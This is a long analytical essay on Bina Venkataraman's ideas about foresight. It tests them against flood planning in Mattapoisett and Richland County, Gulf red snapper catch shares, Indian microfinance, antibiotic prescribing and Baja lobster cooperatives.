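# Bina Venkataraman on building foresight into institutions

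## Flood warnings: why forecasts go unheeded and how to make them vivid

Bina Venkataraman is an American journalist who writes about decisions whose consequences are years away. She was senior adviser for climate change innovation in the Obama White House, where she brought communities, companies and government together to prepare for threats such as pandemics and wildfires, according to TED Radio Hour's *Why some societies successfully prepare for the future — and others fail* (2023). She ran the editorial page of the *Boston Globe* from 2019 to 2022. The *Washington Post* then hired her as its first "columnist of the future". She stayed until August 2025, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Bina Venkataraman*. Her book *The Optimist's Telescope: Thinking Ahead in a Reckless Age* came out in 2019.

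The title of Venkataraman's book, *The Optimist's Telescope*, goes back to the economist A. C. Pigou, who in 1920 blamed shortsightedness on a "faulty telescopic faculty". Venkataraman thinks people can correct this fault. Her argument starts from the observation that people often have information and still decide badly. David Rosenthal, a digital archivist she interviewed for the book, quotes her introduction on DSHR's Blog. In it, she writes that we try too hard to know the exact future and do too little to prepare for the many possible ones. She thinks this is because we have to imagine the future, whereas we feel present wants in the gut. A better forecast may therefore change nothing. She defines foresight as the ability to imagine what may happen and act on it now, which doesn't require predicting anything exactly.

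She offers herself as an example. She once went hiking without tick repellent in the Hudson Valley, which she knew was full of Lyme disease. When a rash appeared on her leg, she ignored it because it did not look like the telltale bullseye. Eight months later, her knee had swollen to the size of a grapefruit and she needed intravenous antibiotics, she said in GBH's *An optimistic vision of the future* (2019).

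The book is about more than personal carelessness, though. In her TED talk, for which Amara's *The power to think ahead in a reckless age* carries the transcript, she puts the blame on the way communities, businesses and institutions work: they measure the wrong things, reward leaders for cleaning up disasters instead of preventing them, and spend their effort on prediction when they should be imagining. She insists that all of this is avoidable. The book closes with five lessons on how to avoid it:

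- Look beyond near-term targets, and measure more than immediate results.
- Stoke the imagination, so that people can picture the range of what may come.
- Create immediate rewards for future goals.
- Direct attention away from immediate urges by changing the cues that set them off.
- Demand and design better institutions, including laws that foster foresight.

Flooding is a good case for trying these out. Forecasters can see a hurricane coming days ahead, and mapmakers know which land lies low. If people still drown in their houses or build on the floodplain, a lack of information is probably not the whole explanation.

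### Why an accurate warning fails

A hurricane warning gives a household a track on a map, a time of landfall and some odds. Venkataraman claims that people decide mostly by mental shortcuts and gut feeling, and take most seriously the threats they can most vividly imagine. Someone who has never seen a flooded street has little experience to draw on when imagining one. Even when people with good forecasts and plenty of money fail to prepare, she says in the talk, it is often because they failed to imagine how dangerous the storm could be.

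Venkataraman has a different explanation for poorer households, drawing on Eldar Shafir and Sendhil Mullainathan's work on scarcity. People short of money or time develop a kind of tunnel vision for the present, and she thinks this is why the poorest families have more trouble heeding hurricane predictions. A vivid picture of the water could help a homeowner who has never thought about it, but it will do much less for a family that can already picture the water but has no car, or no money for three nights in a motel.

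Some of Venkataraman's own examples suggest that officials can also have reasons to ignore a warning, whether or not they can imagine the disaster. In 1998 Smith Dharmasaroja, Thailand's head meteorologist, called for a network of sirens to warn of tsunamis in the Indian Ocean. His superiors argued that sirens might put off tourists, and the government replaced him. Six years later a tsunami killed more than 200,000 people around that ocean, including thousands in coastal Thailand.

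The same doubt applies to her account of the 2014 Ebola outbreak. In the talk, she says that health officials had early warnings and predictive tools but "failed to fathom" that the disease would spread as it did. The book, in a passage reproduced on DSHR's Blog, cites e-mails showing that officials knew the epidemic's potential scope months before they declared an emergency, and that World Health Organization leaders worried about what a declaration would do to the affected countries' economies. These explanations differ, and if the book's version is right, a more vivid picture of the epidemic would have had to compete with a fairly vivid picture of economic damage.

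### Mattapoisett: bands on utility poles

The clearest example of an attempt to help people picture a flood comes from Mattapoisett, Massachusetts. Two hurricanes had flooded the town badly, one in September 1938 and Hurricane Bob in August 1991. In 2015 many residents still remembered even the 1938 storm, though the youngest who did were about eighty.

That year the town began working with the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to find out whether rising seas and storm surges could push salt water into its drinking supply. The work reminded officials of other storm risks and grew into a public campaign called Weather Ready Mattapoisett. The U.S. Climate Resilience Toolkit's *Weather Ready Mattapoisett* (2017) describes how the organisers asked residents for stories, pictures and film of past storms. About a dozen people supplied more than 120 items. The local cable station recorded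 interviews with survivors, and the library hung photographs of the old floods beside pictures of the same places today.

Jared Watson, a 17-year-old who followed a local weather site for fun, marked past flood heights around town for his Eagle Scout project, the community service required to reach the Boy Scouts' highest rank. He chose low-lying spots and worked with the EPA to establish how high the water had stood at each in 1938 and 1991. He and his troop then fixed bands at those heights around more than a dozen utility poles and put up metal signs to explain them, according to Sippican Week's *Mattapoisett Scout posts reminder of hurricanes past* (2016). Residents can now stand beside a pole and see whether the water would have reached their knees or risen over their heads.

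The project cost little, and it lets people measure an elevation on a chart against their own bodies. It is unclear whether it changed what anyone does. The town manager said that visitors find the survivors' stories shocking, and the U.S. Climate Resilience Toolkit concludes that the community is more resilient. But neither the toolkit's account nor the EPA's *Mattapoisett, Massachusetts* (2017) gives a count of households that bought flood insurance, raised a boiler or made an evacuation plan. Watson said only that he hoped the markers would help the town prepare. Plain warnings do sometimes work. In 1991, long before the bands went up, people in the lowest parts of town received evacuation orders, which spared many lives.

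Marking past floods with bands on poles might persuade people that they have seen the worst. The 1938 bands sit three feet above those for 1991, so a resident who knew only Hurricane Bob would have prepared for too little water. A future flood could be higher still. According to Sippican Week's *Mattapoisett gets 'Weather Ready' before next big storm*, the EPA's maps show that a category 4 hurricane could bring a surge of 21 feet in some areas. The campaign's answer was to publish these maps of hypothetical storms alongside the record of real ones, which seems to me wiser than using either alone.

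### Green Diamond: a city on the floodplain

Watson wanted to change how people behave in existing houses, while the question in Richland County, South Carolina, was whether to build new ones.

The land in dispute was a tract of 4,461 acres on the eastern bank of the Congaree River, a few miles from the city of Columbia. A farmer named Burwell Manning had protected it since the early 1960s with more than twenty miles of earth levees. In February 1999 Columbia Venture bought the tract for $18 million and soon announced Green Diamond, a $1 billion development with homes, hotels, golf courses, a retirement village and a theme park. The plan depended on $864 million in public incentives, $80 million in infrastructure financed by county bonds, and higher levees. The Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group that fought the project, reports in *Flooding in Columbia, S.C., gives perspective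 on SELC’s Congaree campaign* that the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) said the levee system would increase flood hazards in neighbouring areas.

Two sets of rules together blocked Green Diamond, rather than a decision by any single official. Justice Kittredge (2015) explained at length how the rules fitted together in *Columbia Venture, LLC v. Richland County*.

FEMA draws the flood maps based on the "100-year flood", which has a one per cent chance of occurring in any given year. The name is unhelpful because, if each year is independent of the last, the chance of at least one such flood during a thirty-year mortgage is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26 per cent. Within the area such a flood would cover, FEMA marks a "regulatory floodway", where the water runs deepest and fastest and where buildings would make the flooding worse. Federal rules allow construction there only if engineers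 can show that it would not raise flood levels.

Richland County went further with a 1994 ordinance that prohibited any levee, fill or structure in the floodway that would impede the free flow of floodwater, which in practice ruled out nearly all building there. The county also required new levees to withstand a 500-year flood with three feet to spare. Michael Criss, a former county planning director, testified that the county set these rules because federal maps rely on historical records and leave out both future urban growth and the heavier storms that climate change may bring. The Mattapoisett bands have the same weakness, and Richland County wrote an allowance for it into law.

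In June 1998, FEMA published a preliminary map that placed most of the tract in the floodway, which put Green Diamond in serious trouble. An earlier would-be buyer walked away because of the map. The County Council had agreed to take responsibility for the levees only if several conditions were met, including that the owners bring them up to FEMA's standards and that the parties settle who would pay for upkeep. Despite this, Green Diamond's backers, who knew about the map, bought the land eight months after it was published.

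Columbia Venture then challenged the map in federal court, where a district judge threw out FEMA's flood elevations because the agency had mistimed its public notices. An appeals court reinstated the elevations in 2009, calling the lapse harmless, and the company dropped its challenge that September. It had also sued the county in 2004, arguing that the restrictions amounted to a "taking" of its property, for which the US Constitution requires compensation.

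American courts usually decide such claims by weighing what the owner could reasonably have expected, how much value the rule destroyed, and what kind of government action it was. The floodway designation had sharply reduced the land's value, which favored the company. But South Carolina's Supreme Court found that the other two factors outweighed this loss, and in August 2015 it ruled unanimously that the county owed nothing. The rules protected the public and applied to more than 16,500 acres across the county. The board of the company's managing partner had itself called Green Diamond "purely speculative in nature", which weakened the company's case on expectations.

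Two months later a great storm flooded much of the site, though the Congaree never reached its 100-year level. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case the following March. The Southern Environmental Law Center's *U.S. Supreme Court denies developer’s claims for reimbursement of failed floodplain development* (2016) took the flood as proof that the center had been right all along. That conclusion is a little hasty, because nobody built the stronger levees, so the flood did not test them. The flood does show that the danger on the map was real, and that water could cover much of the land even when the river was well below its 100-year level.

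Venkataraman presents Green Diamond as a success for foresight, and I think it is one. It strongly supports her lesson about institutions but is rather weak evidence for the one about imagination. The developers had the information and did not lack vision. They also believed, based on a recent appraisal, that they could resell the land for around $30 million if the plan failed. The gamble may have looked sensible to them, since future residents and taxpayers would have carried much of the risk. They were stopped by an ordinance that predated their purchase by five years and by officials and citizens willing to defend it.

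### Her tools, and how to use them

Venkataraman's tools for the imagination all serve what she calls imaginative empathy, which means picturing the experience of a future person, possibly oneself, vividly enough to act on it. In an essay for TED, she recommends starting with a letter to a particular reader, such as a grandchild or an older self, explaining a choice the writer faces today. A project called DearTomorrow collects these letters. Writing the letter is supposed to influence the choice, for instance how the writer votes. A reason for delay that sounds fine at a council meeting may seem weak when the writer has to explain it to a named child.

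Role-playing games do something similar for groups, and the Pentagon has used them for decades. In a flood game, one official might play the mayor and another the manager of a nursing home, while a referee announces hour by hour what the river is doing. Each player has to commit to a move before knowing the outcome, then deal with what the others do. Someone reading a scenario doesn't have to do either. Peter Schwartz, who ran scenario exercises for large corporations, found that planners tend to settle on the one future they prefer or think most likely, which defeats the purpose. Venkataraman complains that neither simple scenario planning nor social discounting, the practice of counting future costs as worth less than present ones, stirs the senses or the emotions enough to move anyone.

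Virtual reality can let people see and hear an event before it happens. Venkataraman said in The European's *Shape the things to come* that it could help people imagine their own old age or the death of coral reefs. It could presumably also show a family its kitchen under four feet of water. It is unclear whether a headset would work better for the price than a metal band on a pole.

She also advises people to consult several historical precedents, because they tend to focus on the most recent disaster and overlook earlier ones. Her favourite example is the Onagawa nuclear power station in Japan. In the 1960s an engineer, Yanosuke Hirai, fought to have it built farther from the coast, on higher ground and behind a higher sea wall. He knew that a tsunami in 869 had flooded the shrine in his home town, a precedent he would have missed if he had looked only at the past century. The earthquake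 of 2011 struck closer to Onagawa than to Fukushima Daiichi, yet the plant came through safely and people from the city took refuge there.

The most structured of the tools is prospective hindsight, in which people assume that something has already happened and explain why. In ordinary planning, they would consider what might happen. The exercise is meant to shift their attention from the odds to the consequences of their current choices.

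A coastal town about to adopt a flood plan could try the following exercise. The chair opens the meeting by reading out a report from ten years ahead: "The hurricane came ashore on Tuesday, where the forecasters said it would. Sixty households on the low streets stayed at home, and the town has no drinking water." Nobody may dispute the report. Everyone spends ten minutes alone writing down how it came about before comparing notes. One member writes that people measured the warning against the last storm, which was smaller. Another writes that the evacuation bus ran only for those who had booked it. The water superintendent writes that the pump controls were still at ground level, and someone else writes that the council let a developer build on the marsh. For each explanation, the group asks which decision in this year's plan or budget would have prevented the problem. They set a date for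 raising the pump controls and name a person responsible. A second round, in which the storm came and everybody got out, helps show what the plan already does well.

### What the experiments measured

The exercise takes little effort and is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than its reputation suggests. Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington published the original experiment in 1989 as *Back to the Future*. They asked people to explain events, and varied separately whether an event lay in the past or the future and whether its outcome was certain. People gave more reasons, and more concrete ones, when they took the outcome as settled, while the shift in time did little by itself. The psychologist Gary Klein later wrote in the *Harvard Business Review* that prospective hindsight improves people's ability to identify the correct reasons for future outcomes by 30 per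 cent. The experiment did not test that, because it had no way of checking whether the reasons people gave were correct.

Klein calls his own version of the method a premortem. In 2010 he, Beth Veinott and Sterling Wiggins tried it on 178 people judging a plan for a flu epidemic, and found that it lowered their confidence in the plan more than listing pros and cons did. Lower confidence is useful if planners are usually overconfident, but the finding doesn't show that they go on to write better plans.

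Research on vivid images has come a little closer to measuring behaviour. In 2011 Hal Hershfield and colleagues put students in a virtual room with a mirror that showed some of them their present face and others a digitally aged one. When asked how they would divide $1,000, those who had seen their aged face put an average of $172 into retirement savings, compared with $80 for the rest. The difference is large, but the money was hypothetical and the students decided on the spot. Hershfield later worked on a field trial, published in 2023, that tracked real pension contributions by nearly 50,000 customers of a Mexican bank. Customers who could see an aged picture of themselves were somewhat more likely to contribute, although only a small minority did so in either group.

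I take this to mean that a vivid image can change real behaviour a little, at least for a while. Flood planning is a harder case than saving for one's own retirement, because the person pictured is often somebody else.

### When the information itself is bad

Rosenthal admires the book's examples, but on DSHR's Blog he objects to Venkataraman's premise that decision-makers have information about future consequences and judge it poorly. He argues that the tobacco industry, and later the fossil fuel industry, spent heavily for decades to corrupt that information, and that social media has since made doing so cheaper. If he is right, people using the book's tools to imagine the future lack reliable information to base it on. Someone who believes that the seas are not rising can write a heartfelt letter to a grandchild and still buy a house on the marsh. An industry can also appeal to people's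 imaginations, and may well have more money to spend on doing so.

The book does not answer him directly. The closest it comes is a passage near the end about research by Paul Bain and colleagues, who found that people who denied climate change would still support measures such as cutting carbon emissions if they heard about a future in which those measures had made society more caring, or more advanced economically and technologically. This is a clever way around disbelief, and it may be enough for some policies, since cleaner energy reduces emissions even if voters back it for the wrong reason. It is less useful for floods, because a county deciding where people may build needs elevations to know where the water will go, and an appealing picture of a kinder society can't provide them.

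Venkataraman's better reply may be her last lesson, which asks for better institutions generally, though she does not present it as a reply. In the talk she also briefly mentions states that have freed their elections from the interests of campaign financiers. Green Diamond shows what better institutions can do when the facts are in dispute. The developer had money, engineers and a strong interest in a different map. It got a hearing and even won a round on a technicality. But FEMA had to base the map on published studies that anyone could contest on scientific grounds, and the developer could not change the result simply by spending more. Most decisions that depend on climate science have had no equivalent procedure, and for those decisions Rosenthal's objection still seems to me to stand.

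## Gulf red snapper: changing what people are paid for and measured by

The captains who overfished red snapper in the Gulf of Mexico could easily imagine the fish running out, because their catches were shrinking. They kept fishing hard because someone else would probably catch any snapper they left in the water. Venkataraman uses their fishery to argue that people will look further ahead if the long-term choice also benefits them in the short run. In her account, a new way of dividing the catch brought the fish back.

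### The race to fish

NOAA Fisheries' *History of Management of Gulf of America Red Snapper* traces the decline of red snapper from 1950, as commercial boats and anglers took more fish and shrimp trawlers caught the young. The agency judges the stock by its spawning potential, which compares the eggs a fish produces over its lifetime with what it would produce in an unfished population. Spawning potential was 2 per cent in 1990, against a target of 26 per cent.

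Managers tried to protect the stock by capping the commercial catch and closing the season once boats had landed that amount. In some years of the 1990s, the season lasted less than two months in total. From 1992, managers also limited what a boat could land per trip to 2,000 pounds for some licences and 200 for others.

The result was what fishermen called a derby. A captain who stayed in port because of a storm lost fish to those who sailed. Crews threw back snapper below the legal size, and many died because the change in pressure on the way up from deep water had injured them. When the whole fleet unloaded at once, the price collapsed. Buddy Guindon, a Texan who used to catch more red snapper than anyone else on the Gulf Coast, did well under the derby and at first opposed any change. "I was still winning," he says in a profile by Vanessa Glavinskas for the Environmental Defense Fund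 (EDF), a group that promoted the new system.

That system, which began in January 2007, uses catch shares, which are rights to a fixed fraction of the total allowed catch. The government gave the shares to existing licence holders based on their past landings. Each January, a share gives its owner a number of pounds of snapper to land at any time that year or lease to someone else.

The race ended almost at once. According to the National Marine Fisheries Service's *Gulf of America Red Snapper Individual Fishing Quota Report* (2025), boats fishing with vertical lines made 2,454 trips in 2007, down from an average of 4,595 in the five years before, and stayed out about twice as long. Crews now land snapper all year round. The average dockside price, in 2024 dollars, rose from $4.31 a pound before the change to $5.32 in its first year. Scarcity may explain part of the rise, because landings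 fell by almost a third. But it can't explain all of it, because the price had reached $6.40 by 2024, even though crews landed more than two and a half times as much that year as in 2007.

### What one per cent is worth

Suppose a fisherman has held 1 per cent of the commercial quota since the beginning. The table compares 2008, when the quota was at its lowest, with 2024. It uses the National Marine Fisheries Service's average prices, in 2024 dollars. The share values are rough because many sellers don't report a believable price.

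| | 2008 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial quota | 2.30 million lb | 7.49 million lb |
| Pounds from a 1% share | 22,973 | 74,938 |
| Dockside price per lb | $5.74 | $6.40 |
| Value of the year's catch | about $132,000 | about $480,000 |
| Price of shares, per lb of quota | $16.45 | $46.08 |
| Value of the 1% share if sold | about $378,000 | about $3.45 million |

Under the old rules, he would have had no guaranteed share in this recovery. A larger quota would have lengthened the race to catch fish, and the fastest fishermen would have taken the extra.

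But owning a share doesn't give a fisherman enough reason to catch less than his quota. Suppose he holds 1 per cent of the total and leaves 1,000 pounds of his quota in the sea, which eventually allows managers to raise the total by 1,500 pounds. He gets only 15 of those pounds, so it makes sense for him to catch all he is allowed. In 2024 the fleet landed 99.5 per cent of its quota. The cap on the total catch is what protects the fish, and owning a share gives him a reason to support a low cap today and to object when a neighbour cheats.

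Venkataraman says catch shares make fishermen more like long-term investors, and share prices offer some support. In 2008 a share cost five times what its owner could earn by leasing out a year's catch. By 2024 it cost nearly eleven times that annual income, which means buyers were willing to wait longer to earn their money back. The Service takes a change of this kind as a sign of longer planning horizons. But buyers may also have grown more confident that the government would keep the programme, and since 2012 they have included people who don't fish.

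### How much of the recovery was due to catch shares

Spawning potential was still only 4.7 per cent in 2005. By 2018 it had risen to 20 per cent, a large recovery but short of the target.

Catch shares were only one of the changes managers made around 2007. They cut the combined quota for commercial crews and anglers from 9.12 million pounds in 2006 to 5 million in 2008, and reduced anglers' bag limit from five fish to two. In the waters where young snapper live, they also aimed to keep shrimp trawling 74 per cent below its 2001–2003 level, a target they later eased to 67 per cent. The Service says the commercial cut came from a stock assessment and the rebuilding plan that followed, and would have happened without catch shares.

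Anglers provide a rough comparison because they fished the same stock with almost half the quota and had no catch shares, apart from a small trial on party boats. They exceeded their quota every year from 2007 to 2013 except 2010, when the Deepwater Horizon oil spill kept boats in port. As fish became more plentiful, anglers caught them faster and managers kept shortening the season. In 2017 private anglers were initially given just three days in federal waters. Commercial crews stayed within their limit throughout, but they had also done so in 2006, the last year of the derby. Catch shares clearly stopped the race to fish, but it is less clear that they were needed to keep the commercial catch within its limit.

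The anglers' seasons have since become much longer, again without catch shares. Since 2020 each Gulf state has set its own rules for private anglers. In 2026 charter boats could fish from June 1 to October 26, according to NOAA Fisheries. The Gilmer Mirror reported in *Federal Red Snapper Season Closes November 20* (2026) that the federal season off Texas stayed open until November 20.

Discards are harder to assess because the Service's observer figures start in 2007. Vertical-line crews threw back 43 snapper for every 100 they landed that year, 85 in 2009 and 10 in 2024. Catch shares themselves caused some waste at first, because longline crews, who mostly fish for other species, kept hooking legal-size snapper without the quota to land them. In 2007 they threw back more than 22 for each one they kept, although observers sampled only 11 of their trips. By 2024 they were throwing back fewer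 than one for every ten they kept. Larger quotas probably explain much of the improvement. In May 2007 managers also lowered the minimum size from 15 inches to 13, which let crews keep fish they would previously have thrown back.

Studies of many fisheries point to a similar conclusion. In *Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?* (2008), Christopher Costello, Steven Gaines and John Lynham examined catch records from 11,135 fisheries, 121 of which used catch shares. They counted a fishery as collapsed when its catch fell below a tenth of its highest recorded level. By 2003, collapse was about half as common among the fisheries with catch shares. However, catch is an imperfect guide to the number of fish, and governments may have chosen healthier fisheries for catch shares, though Costello and his colleagues tried to correct for this. In *Catch shares slow the race to fish* (2017), Anna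 Birkenbach, David Kaczan and Martin Smith compared 39 American fisheries that had catch shares with similar ones that did not, and found that catch shares generally lengthened fishing seasons. Timothy Essington's 2010 study of North American fisheries found that catch shares mainly made catches and fishing pressure steadier from year to year, with little consistent effect on the average size of stocks. Red snapper fits this pattern quite well if the lower catch limits caused most of its recovery.

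### Who owns the fish

The main complaint about catch shares is about who got them. The government held two referendums before going ahead. The voters in the 2004 referendum were mostly holders of the larger licences, along with some captains, and 72 per cent of those who returned a ballot were in favour. Holders of the larger licences then received 91 per cent of the shares.

Ownership has since become more concentrated. The National Marine Fisheries Service counted 554 accounts with shares at the start and 331 at the end of 2024. Nearly all the accounts that disappeared were small. The 14 largest accounts held 37 per cent of the shares at the start, and the 17 largest now hold 47 per cent. No single owner may hold more than about 6 per cent. These figures are an imperfect measure of concentration, because one business can spread its shares over several accounts, and 26 of the lost accounts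 belonged to people who had never used them.

Fishermen without shares have to lease. In 2024 a lease cost $4.32 a pound on average, for fish that sold at $6.40. That leaves $2.08 a pound to cover fuel, bait, ice, the crew's pay and a 3 per cent government fee. Buying enough shares to land one typical vertical-line catch of 2,090 pounds a year would cost about $96,000. Accounts without shares brought in 9 per cent of the catch in 2007 and 45 per cent in 2024, though some of these accounts belong to owners who keep their shares in a separate account.

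The campaign group Food and Water Watch argued that the programme had badly hurt fishermen, and EDF replied that the group's statistics were flawed. A better defence is that the derby supported more boats than the fish could, and the programme explicitly aimed to reduce their number. The fleet fell from an average of 485 boats to 294 in 2009 but was back to 401 by 2024. Another argument for the programme is that leasing lets a crew that catches snapper by accident land it instead of dumping it. The Service, which runs the programme, judged it moderately to highly successful in five-year reviews completed in 2013 and 2021, but asked for more work on excess capacity, discards and the effects on communities.

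None of this requires giving so much of the benefit to the first generation of owners. The government could have auctioned some shares or kept a portion for newcomers. It started a loan programme for buyers in 2021. In January 2025 the Gulf Council, the regional body that writes the rules, said it preferred to limit share accounts to holders of a commercial fishing permit and give everyone else a year to sell. This would exclude pure investors but do little about the price. In June 2026 the council voted to set aside some quota for participants in a sister programme, but for red grouper rather than red snapper, according to the Gulf Council's *June 2026 Liaison Report* (2026).

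The commercial snapper quota has stayed at 7.49 million pounds since July 2023, as NOAA Fisheries (2026) recorded in January. Officials no longer class the stock as overfished, partly because they redefined the threshold in 2017. The stock is still young, and most of the fish that crews and anglers land are under ten. Red snapper can live past fifty, and a ten-year-old produces about four times as many eggs as a five-year-old. The stock estimate dates from 2018, and SEDAR (2026), which organises stock assessments in the region, moved the expert review of a new one from April to September 2026.

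### Loans that paid off other loans

The fishery's old rules rewarded speed. Venkataraman's example of a bad measure comes from the south Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, where microfinance companies made small loans without collateral, mostly to women. The companies tracked the number of new loans and the share of borrowers who repaid, and both looked excellent. But the companies failed to notice that borrowers were using new loans to pay off old ones.

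Imagine a woman who borrows 10,000 rupees and owes 11,000 when the loan falls due. She borrows the 11,000 from a second company to repay the first, and later borrows 12,100 from a third to repay the second. The first two companies now have a perfect repayment record, and the third has a new customer. She will soon owe 13,310 rupees, and none of the money she borrowed after the first loan has gone into her business.

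In October 2010, after reports linking suicides to debt, the state government restricted how companies could collect, and most borrowers stopped paying. Some of the problem did not appear in the companies' records. In *Access to Finance in Andhra Pradesh* (2010), Doug Johnson and Sushmita Meka found that only 11 per cent of rural households owed money to a microfinance company, while 82 per cent owed money to informal lenders.

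Venkataraman would have businesses keep measuring their progress, but against different milestones. In The European she suggests growth in market share or customer loyalty as alternatives to quarterly earnings. In Stephanie Carter's *Bina Venkataraman Talks Future Goals & Forward Thinking* she advises people not to judge their progress by any single number, and to set aside regular time to reflect on long-range goals. Market share would have been a terrible guide in Andhra Pradesh, where companies competing for it lent to women already in debt. A borrower's total debt to all lenders, or her income two years after the loan, would have been more useful. India's central bank moved in this direction in 2011, when it capped a microfinance borrower's total debt and barred more than two microfinance companies from lending to the same person.

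Fewer loans would not necessarily have been better. Emily Breza and Cynthia Kinnan found in *Measuring the Equilibrium Impacts of Credit* (2021) that wages and household spending fell in districts outside the state when lenders hurt by the crisis had to cut back there.

### Small rewards and small reminders

People with good long-term goals can still give in to temptation, so Venkataraman also wants immediate rewards. She likes Britain's Premium Bonds, on sale since 1956, whose holders give up regular interest for a chance at monthly cash prizes. She cites Peter Tufano's finding that people tend to put money into such schemes instead of gambling it.

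Her example of a changed cue has better evidence than most of the book's cases, because researchers tested it in a randomised trial. Michael Hallsworth and colleagues published the results in 2016 as *Provision of social norm feedback to high prescribers of antibiotics in general practice*. The trial covered 1,581 family doctors' practices in England that were among the top fifth of antibiotic prescribers in their area. England's chief medical officer wrote to about half of them, chosen at random, to say that 80 per cent of local practices prescribed fewer antibiotics per head. Over the next six months, these practices prescribed about 127 antibiotic items per 1,000 patients, against 131 in the others, a difference of 3.3 per cent, or roughly 73,000 prescriptions. Leaflets and posters for patients, tested separately, made no detectable difference.

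Venkataraman calls the campaign "hugely successful", which is generous for a 3 per cent fall in prescriptions, though the letters cost very little. The letters compared doctors on the total amount of antibiotics they prescribed, although she says the comparison was about prescribing the wrong ones. The trial therefore doesn't show how many of the avoided prescriptions were unnecessary.

### Whether the successes can grow

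David Rosenthal thinks all of Venkataraman's successes would be very hard to scale up to match the problems they address. Many of her examples support him. Her answer to soil erosion is a perennial grain that twenty farmers had agreed to plant. Her other remedy for overprescribing, having colleagues go over doubtful prescriptions with the doctor in person, works but takes more staff time than hospitals can spare. The English letters are a partial exception because they went out across the whole country, but their effect was small.

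Catch shares have spread to many fisheries, and lobster fishermen in Baja California have done well with a related system of fishing rights. But catch shares work only where scientists can estimate the stock and officials can track the boats. Rosenthal also doubts that anyone could have introduced them in the Gulf before the fishery was close to ruin, and the dates support his view. Regulators approved a first version in 1995, Congress blocked it with a moratorium that lasted until 2000, and the programme began seventeen years after the stock's lowest point.

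His objection is strongest against Eagle Capital Management, an investment firm that Venkataraman praises for its patience. Eagle buys companies it considers undervalued and waits. It did poorly for five years in the 1990s, then more than made up for this in 1999 and 2000. From 1998 to 2018, she writes, it earned over 13 per cent a year on average, more than double the return of the S&P 500 index of large American companies. At 13 per cent a year, $1,000 grows to about $11,500 in twenty years, compared with about $3,500 at half that rate.

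Eagle could buy shares cheaply because impatient investors were selling them cheaply. If everyone copied it, they would bid up the same shares and the bargains would disappear. Rosenthal accepts that the world would be better off, and thinks the 2008 financial crisis would not have happened, but Eagle would have been an ordinary firm. The prospect of profits like Eagle's therefore can't make the whole market patient, because those profits shrink as more investors join in. With catch shares, by contrast, a captain who would lose fish to the others by holding back alone gains once a legal limit binds the whole commercial fleet.

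Eagle's record is also weaker evidence for patience than it looks, because Venkataraman chose the firm knowing its results. An equally patient firm that picked the wrong companies would have had five bad years too, and might well have lost its clients by then.

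## Lobster cooperatives and a rebuilt shrine: treating resources as shared heirlooms

Venkataraman keeps a dilruba, a bowed Indian string instrument, in her living room. It belonged to her great-grandfather, the music critic K. V. Ramachandran, whom she never knew. In the talk that Amara transcribes, she says he gave it to her grandmother while his wife was pawning the family's belongings. In *The Keepers of the Heirlooms*, she recounts that when the instrument came down from the top of her grandmother's armoire decades later, its neck had warped and its gourd had collapsed. She had it restored.

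No law stops Venkataraman from selling the heirloom, but she feels that she can't, because it belongs to earlier and later generations as much as to her. This motive differs from the one behind catch shares, because the keeper of an heirloom expects no profit from handing it over.

In her essay for TED, Venkataraman contrasts heirlooms with legacies. A bench or building with the donor's name on it is a legacy, and it stays as the donor left it. A fund for educating young people is closer to an heirloom, because each generation can spend the income on whatever its students need. Recipients may use and adapt an heirloom but must not use it up. When a whole community takes on this duty, she calls the resource a shared heirloom. The distinction is less clear than she suggests, since a donor's conditions can make a fund as hard to adapt as a building.

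### The lobstermen of Baja California

Around 2008, Venkataraman spent several weeks with lobstermen from nine villages on the Pacific coast of Mexico's Baja peninsula. In an excerpt from the book, published by Grist, she traces their caution to the 1980s, when erratic El Niño weather made the local population of abalone, a valuable shellfish, crash. Village leaders then banded together to protect the lobster so that their sons and grandsons could make a living from it.

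Each team sets baited traps on the seabed under buoys in its own colours and returns a few days later to winch them up. The men measure the catch with calipers and throw back small lobsters, which need time to grow, and the biggest, which make good breeding stock. A federation of the cooperatives divides the season's allowed catch among them, keeps poachers out and checks that the villages are honest with one another. Venkataraman says the cooperatives rely little on the government to enforce their rights.

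Cunningham (2013) gives the Mexican state a much larger role in *Catch Shares in Action*, a case study for EDF, the group that promoted the Gulf snapper programme. The government began organising cooperatives in the 1930s and gave those on this coast fishing permits in 1948. In 1992, at their request, it granted them exclusive rights to nine stretches of coast for twenty years. It renewed these for another twenty in 2012, so the sons' inheritance depends on a government concession that expires in 2032. Government scientists recommend a limit on lobster traps for the region, and a federal agency allots some of the traps to each cooperative, which divides them among its boats. The cooperatives pay for their own patrols, spending about $1 million a year on equipment such as radar, boats and night-vision goggles, but federal officials prosecute the poachers.

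The heirloom explanation fits abalone less well. The same cooperatives had held abalone permits since 1948 and had the same sons to pass the fishery on to. Yet Cunningham reports that abalone around one island, Isla Natividad, had been declining since the 1960s, well before the crash. In 2005 poachers still took the equivalent of 27 per cent of the official abalone catch. Wanting to pass the fishery on was evidently not enough to protect it. Exclusive rights came later, and some cooperatives have since closed patches of seabed to all fishing. Researchers found denser stocks and larger lobsters inside these reserves.

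The lobster fishery seems to be in good condition. The Marine Stewardship Council, a non-profit that sets standards for sustainable fishing, lists it as certified since 2004, with a certificate that runs to June 2027. The fishery's reported catch in 2025 was 1,669 tonnes, about 12 per cent below the 1,898 tonnes that Cunningham gives for 2011. The drop may mean little, because the two figures may not cover the same cooperatives.

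Venkataraman contrasts these villages with Mexico's Yucatán peninsula, where she says fishermen were decimating the lobster. That contrast has weakened, because a small-scale fishery in two nature reserves there has earned the same certificate, according to the Marine Stewardship Council's *Sian Ka'an and Banco Chinchorro lobster fishery earns MSC certification*. The fishery's success may still help her case, because cooperatives run it too, and members of one cooperative hold individual plots of seabed.

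The political scientist Elinor Ostrom spent much of her career studying why some shared resources survive. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she examined Swiss pastures, Spanish irrigation canals and other cases, some of them centuries old, and listed eight features shared by those that lasted. Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor Tomás reviewed 91 studies in 2010 and found good support for her list. The Baja lobster cooperatives have most of the eight features. Everyone knows where the fishing grounds end and who may use them. The fishermen help make the rules and watch one another, and the state recognises their right to do so. Membership is hard to get. On Isla Natividad an apprentice works for ten years, at first building traps or driving the catch to market, before he can vote.

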